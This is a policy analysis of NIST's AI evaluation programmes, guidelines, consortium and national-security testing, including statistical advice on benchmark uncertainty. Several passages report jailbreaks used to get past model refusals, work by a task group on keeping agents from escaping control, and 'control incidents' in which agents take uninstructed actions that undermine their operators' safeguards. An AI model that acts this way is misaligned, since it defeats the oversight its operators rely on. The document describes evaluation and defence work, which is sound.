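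A benchmark loses its value once its questions get into models' training data, because a high score may then reflect memorisation. AITE addresses this with sequestered data, which NIST holds and does not release. It has two kinds of participant, data providers and model providers (NIST, 2026). A data provider contributes an original dataset that others cannot obtain and a task to perform on it, and learns how leading models do on that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST promises to publish each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

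Anyone who accepts the rules may enter, including companies and universities. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* adds that NIST will protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for material that is sensitive but not secret. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, but chooses datasets by how easily it can add them and how useful they are likely to be.

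The first three tasks test large vision-language models, which take in both images and text. One concerns quantum dots, tiny structures used in quantum devices. Another uses genomics data, and the third, which NIST classes as public safety, is recognising events in video. AITE had results from only one model when it launched in July, and the evaluation period began in August. NIST wants eventually to offer hundreds of tests, but its four-phase road map has no dates because progress depends on staff capacity and how many organisations join.

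NIST cautions that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new data or new tasks. Hidden test data also become less reliable with repeated use, though more slowly than public data, because a developer who submits many versions of a model can use the scores to learn what works on that dataset without seeing it.

### Where the answers are mixed

The four questions give a fairly commercial picture of these programmes, with exceptions.

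| Programme | What it measures | Harm in view | Who can act | Is a high score evidence of danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI | How well text passes for human, and how well detectors catch it | Deception | Developers of detectors; publishers | For a generator, yes; for a detector, no |
| ARIA | How well an application serves real users | Bad advice, leaks, broken rules | Developers; organisations that deploy chatbots | Yes, mainly for the user |
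| AITE | Skill on specialised scientific and practical tasks | None in particular | Developers; data owners | No |

Of NIST's evaluation programmes, the GenAI challenge comes closest to risk testing. A prompter who gets a model to write a falsehood most readers would believe has shown a skill useful for propaganda. However, NIST does not compare prompters with people who write propaganda without a model, so the challenge cannot measure uplift. The challenge also has no link to an agency that would respond to a worrying result.

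ARIA's claim depends on its TV spoilers test. Testers can try to break a chatbot's rules about spoilers without handling anything hazardous, and NIST can publish the results. But developers train their models heavily to refuse requests about weapons and hardly at all to withhold spoilers, so the test may not show whether a chatbot would refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. It is better evidence of how well a chatbot would protect a company's confidential data, because that rule is also one the company has added to a general-purpose model.

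AITE has no such double purpose so far. The genomics task involves biology, but NIST lists it as an image-analysis problem and doesn't name any harm the task is meant to detect.

### Is this the right thing to measure?

One argument for these programmes is that organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, police forces and travel companies, need to know how often a system fails on their own material, which a general leaderboard rarely shows. Most of them lack the data and equipment to run a proper test, and AITE is meant to fill that gap. Unreliable systems also cause harm well short of catastrophe, for example when a meal planner gives a coeliac patient a recipe with wheat in it. The programmes also have scientific value, because tests that leave people out can give the wrong answer. In ARIA's pilot, results from scripted prompts differed from those of field testers, much as results on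 question sets differed from laboratory results in Hong and colleagues' trial.

NIST's stated aims support the objection that none of this work targets catastrophic harm. In March 2026 NIST listed ITL's focus areas as changing how people measure AI trustworthiness, helping others make informed decisions about using AI, positioning the United States to "dominate" technical standards, and enabling innovative uses of AI. NIST promises the public that AITE will speed up AI innovation. The documents for the three programmes mention wider dangers only in passing. Besides the national security remark in the GenAI report, NIST's *AI Evaluations*, a May 2024 overview of ARIA, includes informing "other AI safety evaluation efforts" among its goals. None of the tasks described above involves weapons, attacks on infrastructure or models that escape human control.

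The objection describes the programmes correctly, but it is weaker as a criticism of NIST because testing for such harm is CAISI's job. It is better read as a complaint about how NIST divides its money and staff between the programmes and CAISI. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the main reason for governments to test AI would move some of ITL's budget to CAISI, while someone who worries about faulty products would not.

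The programmes have produced little that a deployer could use, which is a problem for the case for reliability testing. GenAI's published results cover summaries by models that were already dated when the report came out, ARIA's index does not yet support comparisons between products, and AITE started with one model. A company choosing a chatbot in autumn 2026 would have found a method in ARIA's manual, but would have had to recruit the testers and run the test itself.

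## What do NIST's guidelines and standards say about how to measure a model?

NIST also writes guidance for people who run their own tests. Most of it is in the AI 800 series, a set of voluntary documents on advanced models, and in drafts that NIST prepares for private standards bodies. NIST gives careful advice on how to run a benchmark and how far to trust the score, but much less on what score should cause concern. The AI 800 document that deals most directly with misuse has been a draft since 2024.

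### AI 800-1: misuse

AI 800-1 covers how developers can limit the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, released the first draft in July 2024 and the second, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in the last week of the Biden administration. According to TrustThink's summary of the second draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the advice is mainly for the company that first builds a model, and runs from threat modelling through evaluation and deployment to disclosure. A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it, and at which step a model would help them.

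Comments on the draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST has apparently neither finalized nor withdrawn it since. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, a page in a policy tracker, still listed the draft as in consultation after the deadline. In March 2026 NIST showed its advisory committee a list of its AI evaluation guidelines that included the next three documents in the series and two planned ones, but not AI 800-1.

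This may be partly because the subject is difficult. Abbate and Lekas, of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, welcomed the 2024 draft partly because it was clear about open problems, including an uncertain link between a model's measured capability and the risk of harm, immature methods for testing safeguards, and the difficulty of profiling malicious actors. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, asked for more guidance on elicitation and robust safeguards, according to a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur.

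### AI 800-2: running a benchmark

CAISI released a draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March, and does not seem to have published a final version. The draft covers automated benchmarks, which software runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI drew on its experience of testing frontier models with American developers.

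NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It also asked commenters when other kinds of evaluation are more useful. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that they are more useful for assessing biological risk.

CAISI has since turned to tests with people. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February. Uplift studies can measure how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks or with ordinary work. The AI Action Plan also asks NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity, so good methods for these studies would be useful for both purposes.

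### AI 800-3: accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

Testers often report a benchmark result as one number, the share of answers the model got right. In NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of AI 800-3, CAISI and ITL explain that this number can be used to measure either benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on the benchmark's own questions, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions.

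The two estimates are often close, but their uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the testers have all the questions, so the uncertainty comes only from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts. For generalized accuracy, it also comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

AI 800-3 separates these sources of variation with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard statistical method that few AI testers use. For answers that are either right or wrong, the simplest version is:

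log [p / (1 − p)] = capability − difficulty

p is the chance that a given model answers a given question correctly. Software estimates each model's capability and each question's difficulty from the right and wrong answers. If a model has a 70% chance on an average question, the left-hand side is 0.85. On a question one unit harder, its chance falls to 46%. The method usually treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. The spread of that distribution measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the remaining variation is the model's inconsistency on a single question.

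NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method produced narrower uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, but it depends on more assumptions. For example, if a benchmark contained a cluster of nearly impossible questions, a bell-shaped distribution of difficulty would fit poorly and the interval could be misleading. NIST notes that testers can check some of the assumptions. A tester deciding whether a model is safe to release might still prefer a simpler method, because an interval that is too wide is less dangerous than one that is too narrow.

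The method also gives testers information about the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. If the same is true of questions about weapons, experts would be poor judges of which ones a model is likely to fail.

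### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions ten times each and gets 70% of the 2,000 answers right. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how much the score would typically vary if someone repeated the test. The standard error depends on how similar the ten answers to each question are.

Each answer counts as 1 or 0, so the variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Part of this variance comes from differences between questions and the rest from inconsistency on the same question. Let ρ be the share that comes from differences between questions. If ρ is 0, the model has the same 70% chance on every question. If ρ is 1, it always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. With n questions and K answers to each, textbook formulas give:

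standard error for the benchmark = √[0.21 × (1 − ρ) / nK]

standard error for the wider class = √[0.21 × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / nK]

| Share of variance between questions (ρ) | Standard error for the benchmark | Standard error for the wider class | 95% interval for the wider class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 point | 1.0 point | 68.0% to 72.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 points | 2.4 points | 65.3% to 74.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 points | 63.6% to 76.4% |

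A tester who treats all 2,000 answers as independent gets a standard error of 1.0 point. If the model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, the other nine answers add no information, and the standard error for the wider class of questions is 3.2 points, the same as asking each question once.

Suppose a rival model scores 74% on the same test. If all the answers are independent, the four-point difference has a standard error of 1.4 points and is statistically significant. If both models always repeat their answers and the tester simply compares the two averages, the standard error is 4.5 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

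Because both models answered the same questions, the tester can do better by comparing them question by question. If the rival gets every question right that the first model does, plus eight more, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.4 points and the rival's lead is convincing. If it instead gets 28 questions right that the first model missed, but misses 20 that the first model got right, the standard error is 3.5 points and the lead is not convincing. The average scores are the same in both cases, so a published ranking should include the results for each question, or at least a proper interval for the difference. This also helps explain why NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

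Suppose officials require stronger safeguards once a model can answer 75% of the wider class of questions. If the answers are independent, the model that scored 70% is clearly below the threshold, because its interval ends at 72.0%. If the answers repeat, the interval extends to 76.4%, and the officials cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Asking each question a hundred times would not help. The officials would need about 320 questions, roughly the number in the Virology Capabilities Test.

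The consequences of a mistake also differ. Overstating the evidence in a ranking may lead a buyer to pay for a model that is no better than its rival, while overstating the evidence that a model is below a danger threshold may lead officials to clear a model that should have had more safeguards. The tester therefore needs to show that the whole confidence interval for the model's score lies below the threshold. Showing that the score is not significantly above the threshold is not enough, because a small test will nearly always produce that result.

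### Which parts apply to dangerous capabilities?

The statistics apply to a virology test as much as to a mathematics test, and they matter more for long tasks such as breaking into a practice network. Such tasks are expensive to build, so a test may have only a few. With ten tasks, a 70% score could have a standard error as high as 14.5 points, even if the model tries each task many times.

For misuse, however, the average score can be the wrong measure, because an attacker who can recognise a correct answer can keep asking until one appears. In the example, given ten attempts per question, a model with a 70% chance on every question would answer almost all of them correctly at least once, while a model that always answers the same 140 questions correctly and always misses the rest would still get only 70%.

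NIST found a milder version of this difference in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. But they answered individual table questions more consistently, so an attacker would gain more from repeated attempts at the logic questions. Testers could report both the average and the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once. The second figure reflects an attacker's chances only if the attacker can check the answers, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial often could not tell that a DNA sequence was wrong.

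Elicitation is a harder problem, because standard errors don't account for it. If a model scores 70% with a basic set-up but would score 85% with better tools, testing it on thousands more questions only makes the 70% estimate more precise. This may not matter to a company choosing a product, as long as the set-up resembles the one it will use, but it matters to a security agency, because an attacker may have found the better set-up. AI 800-2 is of some help here, and the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's government AI safety institute, refers readers to it and other sources for advice on designing the software around an agent and the closed environment in which to test it.

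The guidance is weakest on how a score relates to harm. The 75% threshold in the example was arbitrary. Justifying a real threshold would require a threat model showing which people lack which skill, and how much a model with that score would help them. A threat model would also define the larger set of questions that the benchmark is meant to represent. AI 800-3's calculations assume that the benchmark questions are a fair sample of that set, but for a biological weapon the set is the problems a real attacker would face, and nobody can draw a random sample of those. AI 800-1 was meant to help developers with threat models, so its apparent abandonment leaves a gap.

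### AI 800-4: monitoring after release

AI 800-4, published in 2026, covers the monitoring of AI systems once people are using them. For the report, CAISI held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the research. *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, a blog post by the software company RadarFirst, lists the report's six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

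Monitoring deployed models could reveal dangers that tests before release miss, such as a new way to get past a model's safeguards. But *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) mostly describes gaps, barriers and open questions, and quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. NIST has since given more practical advice on a narrower problem. In October 2026, it and two security agencies issued voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

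### Drafts for the standards bodies

American technical standards mostly come from private organisations, where experts negotiate the text and can take years to agree. NIST began its "zero drafts" project in 2025 to speed this up. It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, then writes and revises a full draft, which it submits to a standards body as a proposal. The body can still change the text, and any resulting standard is voluntary.

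The pilot covers two topics. The first is public documentation for models and datasets, with lists of the fields that a document should or could contain. NIST published a full draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The second is "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV), which was still an outline at the end of July. NIST had said that the TEVV draft would "not focus on specific TEVV methods". The draft will provide a general framework, which NIST intends to fit with international standards on AI testing.

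Under the NIST outline, an organisation would start from its own objectives, derive requirements from them, and set up governance processes to choose suitable tests. A related NIST draft from August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, describes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment, also around the organisation's objectives. NIST's reason, a fair one, is that AI has too many uses for one set of tests.

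If an auditor later used such a standard for conformity assessment, a company could pass by setting objectives, choosing tests and keeping records. It could pass even if its model helped people make weapons, as long as testing for that was never one of its objectives. A standard for dangerous capabilities would need some objectives set by outsiders and a defined result that counts as failure. Process standards still have some value, since an outsider can't check a company's result without a record of how the company got it. NIST's documentation draft would help provide that record if developers included their test methods.

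The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI launched on 17 February 2026, is more clearly commercial. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* describes it as the first US government programme aimed specifically at interoperability and security standards for agents. CAISI plans to support industry-led standards, do research, write guidelines and consult outside groups. ITL has also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, or how a system identifies an agent and determines what it may do.

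Companies need such standards before their agents can deal with one another safely. The standards could also make an agent's actions easier to trace after an attack, but they would not help anyone measure how capable an attacker's agent is. The security side of the initiative is closer to risk testing. NIST received about 400 responses when it asked how to measure and improve the security of agents. In March it was planning guidelines on that subject, and others to help developers prevent distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. The distillation guidelines would protect developers' investments, and might also protect the public if the copies lack the original's safeguards.

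### Who uses the documents?

NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy AI and independent testing organisations. It also sought comments from people who read test results, such as procurement specialists. In its slides, NIST presents the series as its response to the Action Plan's call for guidelines that federal agencies can use for their own evaluations.

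There is limited evidence that the guidelines are being used, and most of it concerns AI 800-2. The clearest case is Singapore AISI, which cited it in July 2026 as a source for tests of agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST its researchers' findings on how reliably agents perform. Neither example shows that a developer has changed how it tests. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so outsiders have little way of knowing what developers think of it.

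## Who sits in NIST's AI consortium, and does membership shape what is measured?

Organisations that want a say in how NIST measures AI can comment on its drafts or join the NIST AI Consortium. NIST called for members in November 2023 and had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). It announced the first members on 8 February 2024, when the group was called the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. By March 2026 NIST counted more than 290 member organisations. On 29 May it renamed the consortium, announced new aims and invited other organisations to join.

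### What members sign

Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which outside bodies work with a US federal laboratory. Under a CRADA, federal law lets the laboratory give its partners staff time, equipment and facilities, but not money. NIST's list of expected contributions from members includes expertise, models, data or products, support for projects, and space for meetings, but not money. NIST screens applicants and admits those with complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not.

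The contract also restricts what members do and say. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, each organisation must name everyone who takes part, including people who only help informally. Members may describe the consortium in public only with a set statement, which includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products there or endorse them. NIST also has a procedure for clearing members' op-eds. These rules stop companies from advertising membership as a seal of approval, but they also make it hard for members to criticise the consortium's direction publicly.

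### Who is on the list

NIST's member list, updated on 20 October 2026, has 190 entries. The count below treats each entry as one member, so Duquesne University and the universities at Albany and Buffalo, which have two entries each, count twice. It groups organisations by their main activity. AI developers are companies that train general-purpose language models and offer them to others: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The "other technology firms" group includes software firms that also train some models, such as Salesforce, and companies that sell AI testing. A few borderline cases could be sorted differently.

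| Kind of member | Entries | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 12 | 6% | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Other technology firms | 52 | 27% | Cisco, Palantir, Scale AI |
| Users in industry and finance | 20 | 11% | Boeing, JPMorgan Chase, Merck |
| Consultancies, law firms, certifiers | 15 | 8% | Deloitte, DLA Piper, Intertek |
| Trade and professional associations | 17 | 9% | Frontier Model Forum, Bank Policy Institute |
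| Universities | 44 | 23% | Cornell, MIT, University of Maryland |
| Civil society and independent research | 28 | 15% | METR, RAND, World Privacy Forum |
| Governments | 2 | 1% | State of Kansas, the US cybersecurity agency CISA |

Companies make up 99 of the 190 entries, or 52%. Adding the associations, most of which represent businesses, raises the share to 61%. AI developers are a small minority, only slightly more numerous than the ten or so groups that work mainly on severe risks from AI, including METR, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, is now a member, though TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* noted at the time that it was missing from the first list.

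NIST has not explained why the list is about a hundred names shorter than its March figure. Existing members did not have to reapply after the reorganisation, but they had to sign an amended CRADA, so the missing organisations may have declined or not yet signed. Of the 22 names under "A" on the first list from NIST (2024), only seven remain. The missing include the consulting firm Accenture, the chip maker AMD, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Six of the seven that remain are companies, but one letter is too small a sample to show that non-profits left at a higher rate.

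### Who does the work?

Consortium members have no control over what NIST publishes, and some of CAISI's closest partners work with it under separate agreements. Developers use such agreements to give CAISI access to unreleased models. METR, RAND and Scale AI are in the consortium but also have their own agreements with the centre, and NIST credits these agreements with providing private benchmarks and proprietary data. The October list includes the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids but not SecureBio, the group behind the Virology Capabilities Test, which has its own agreement with CAISI.

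Inside the consortium, members work in task groups. NIST announced six in May 2026 and has since added one called Task Group 8. (The number suggests a seventh, which was not among the groups NIST announced.)

| Task group | What it is to do | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | Help draft a standard for checking that a system meets its requirements | Standards and conformity assessment |
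| AI Documentation Cards | Write templates for describing datasets, models and tests | Buyers, auditors |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Build a tool kit for ARIA | Reliability of applications |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identify gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Any kind of test |
| BENGAL | Study leaks, false information, faulty reasoning and attacks, with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder | Intelligence analysis |
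| Chemical and Biological Security | Share approaches to measurement | Testing for help with weapons |
| Task Group 8 | Discuss agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment | Preventing agents from escaping control |

Two of the seven groups deal directly with catastrophic harm. NIST said it was "restarting" the chemical and biological group, so that group had stopped meeting at some point. The rest of the consortium had also been quiet, since NIST expected its activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. Members may not get to join the most sensitive work. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, NIST alone will decide who takes part in any consortium research related to national security.

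NIST does not publicly name the groups' leaders or members. It has promised that the consortium's work will be "open and transparent", but says it will give the full list of activities, goals and outcomes to members. An outsider can therefore count the organisations in the consortium but cannot tell who takes part when a group discusses how to test a model.

### Task Group 8

The newest group illustrates the problem well because it deals with the developers' own conduct. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from industry, government, universities and civil society. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency then planned to bring together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents to discuss how to handle incidents. Members of the group then commented on the ten voluntary practices that NIST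 and two security agencies published on 16 October, according to ExecutiveGov.

The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. An agent hijacked by an attacker counts as instructed, so its actions usually fall outside the definition. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that the agencies wrote the practices from the laboratories' point of view. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those victims were organisations that train or evaluate agents, the document's main audience.

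This could be a sign of influence, since people who run agents would think first about their own problems. A simpler explanation is that the agencies set out to cover incidents during training and evaluation, and wanted to separate cases where the AI system causes the trouble from ordinary cyber-attacks, where it is the target. NIST also plans wider guidance on misuse and malfunction. The practices are demanding and include independent external auditors, risk assessments before training begins and strict limits on network access, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A group that wanted to protect developers from scrutiny would probably not have wanted the auditors, although the advice is voluntary and developers can ignore it.

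### Traces of influence

The clearest published example of members shaping NIST's work is a classification of the tools that agents use. In January 2025, about 140 experts at a consortium workshop suggested seven ways to sort these tools, including by function, access, severity of possible harm and ease of monitoring. NIST developed two schemes in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August. One sorts tools by whether they help a model perceive, reason or act. The other sorts them by whether they can change things or only read them, and by whether they work in a trusted environment.

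NIST did not develop the proposal to sort tools by severity of harm because the harm depends on where a company deploys the tool. The decision is therefore not clear evidence that NIST favoured describing products over assessing risk. The second scheme is also useful for security, since an agent that can write files while reading untrusted web pages is an obvious target for hijackers. NIST did not publish who made each proposal, so outsiders cannot check whether companies preferred the two it developed.

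Comments on drafts leave a better record, and anyone can send them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that NIST received over 80 substantive comments when it asked about the security of agents, and that they mainly called for extending existing frameworks instead of building a new regime. Murray, in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, responded for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit and consortium member. Two other current members, the Software & Information Industry Association and METR, commented on AI 800-1, the guidance on misuse. After industry had commented, NIST's second draft still covered catastrophic risks, with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The guidance stalled only after the change of administration.

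The biggest change, from safety to innovation, also came from the White House. In early 2025 NIST sent its partners a new agreement in which it told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" and removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of them. Smith (2025) criticises the change as short-sighted and notes that the language echoes a January executive order. The consortium's members were previously meant to build a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI", but in 2026 the purpose became to "promote the development and use of AI". The new description repeats a sentence from the AI Action Plan almost word for word, and FedScoop also traces the new name and scope to the plan. Companies may have lobbied the White House for this, but they would not have needed the consortium to do so.

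### Has industry captured the consortium?

Because NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, the concern about capture is that the companies will steer its scientists towards tests that help sell products and away from tests that might embarrass them. A large company can send someone to every task group, while a non-profit with a dozen staff has to choose among them. The companies also know most about the systems. They have a reason to keep the templates that the groups draft undemanding, because they will have to fill them in if a standards body later adopts them. Easy questions could get most of the attention even if everyone acted in good faith.

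The usual reply is that NIST needs the developers. They hold the newest models and employ many of the people who understand them, and no law obliges them to share either with the consortium. Tests designed without them could be out of date or wrong. Groups that worry about catastrophe also joined, including METR, whose founder, Elizabeth Barnes, told NIST at the launch that she was excited to help advance evaluation as a science. The corporate members also have different interests. A bank that buys AI wants tests that expose its suppliers' faults, and firms that sell testing benefit from demanding tests.

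This reply gives a good reason to include developers, but it does not answer the charge about the agenda. Because participation is voluntary, NIST may avoid a topic if it expects companies to walk away, and that influence leaves no trace. NIST also depends less on companies' participation in the consortium than the reply suggests, since CAISI gets access to unreleased models through the separate agreements. On the public evidence, presidential policy explains the change in the consortium's aims better than capture by its members does. Whether companies shape the detailed work of the task groups is unclear.

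NIST would need to publish several records to settle whether membership shapes what is measured: the members and leaders of each group, the topics members proposed that it rejected, and successive drafts with the comments on each and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Researchers could then check whose view NIST usually adopted when developers disagreed with other members. They would also have to consider whether NIST was following White House instructions, or whether the developers were right.

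Researchers could try a small version of this once NIST publishes its planned guidelines on agent security, because the comments on that subject are in a public docket. Most commenters asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks, so doing that would be weak evidence of capture if universities and non-profits were among them. It would be more informative to check whether NIST adopted requests that only the developers made.

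## What does the US government test for national security reasons?

The consortium's members discuss how to measure AI, but CAISI's staff test the models, often with help from other federal agencies. In March 2026 NIST divided this testing into four lines of work. CAISI runs automated benchmarks of general ability in mathematics, reasoning and software engineering. Its national security evaluations measure cyber, chemical and biological skills that have both civilian and harmful uses. It also tests new Chinese models soon after their release, and measures how well agents resist attackers who try to take them over.

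Little is public about some of this work. CAISI has published detailed results on Chinese models, but its agreements with American developers provide for sharing results in confidence.

### Access to the models

CAISI gets early access to American models through memoranda of understanding with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with the centre in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

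The May agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers need these versions because a model's refusal to answer a question about nerve agents doesn't show whether it could answer. They can measure the model's knowledge on these versions, then try to get past the refusals on the version the public will use. Developers can use the results to improve their safeguards.

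### The TRAINS taskforce

NIST's scientists know how to measure things, but much of the government's expertise on weapons is in other agencies, so in November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its members came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also joined (Defense One, *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security*, 2024), as did ten national laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

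In March 2026 the taskforce still had the same member departments and agencies, and CAISI chaired it. It aims to organise joint testing across the government, draw on each agency's specialists, and pass findings to national security officials "for use in their mission space". Those officials can act on a warning, unlike most readers of a public leaderboard, but they could also use the findings to choose tools for their own operations. MeriTalk lists conventional military capabilities among the subjects the taskforce was set up to cover, along with nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

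The evaluations CAISI has published since then do not carry the taskforce's name, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the testing the taskforce's members do. NIST's March description of the national security evaluations covers only cyber, chemistry and biology, and the nuclear work is done mainly at the national laboratories.

### DeepSeek and its successors

The AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, including how closely their answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI ran its own copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using the company's online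 service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It could do this because the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

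Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that American AI "dominates". The cost evidence for this was selective, because NIST reported only that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026, CAISI reported that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheaper than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). This counts against the suspicion that the centre only publishes results that suit the administration.

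The May evaluation also shows that independent testing can give a less favourable result than a developer's own figures. V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on the set of tests CAISI had committed to in advance. The gap was especially clear on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public software benchmark, they scored 74% and 81%. DeepSeek may have picked favourable tests, or the public questions may have leaked into training data.

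To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses the simple model of capability and difficulty described under AI 800-3. It expresses capability in points, where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference that means about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimates the lag by finding an older American model with a score similar to V4 Pro's, here GPT-5, and counting the months between its release and V4 Pro's.

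By July the lag seemed shorter. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December in overall ability and Opus 4.6 from February on cyber tasks (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)). That is a lag of about six months overall and four on cyber. These figures interest officials who track competition with China. They also matter for safety, because defenders can use them to estimate roughly how long they have after the release of a closed American model with a new hacking skill before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

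The method is better for ranking models than for finding the most a model can do. CAISI gave all the models the same standard agent software and limited how much text they could process, which makes the comparison fair but may hide what they could do with better elicitation. Small choices also affect the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended.

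### Safeguards that anyone can remove

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. It never refused any of ten practical tasks in developing exploits (working attacks on software weaknesses) when CAISI stated no malicious purpose. This is difficult for developers to address because a model can't easily distinguish a defender from an attacker.

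GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so a confident, detailed and wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even though it might not help anybody. The results are weak evidence of whether the model would be useful to someone making a weapon.

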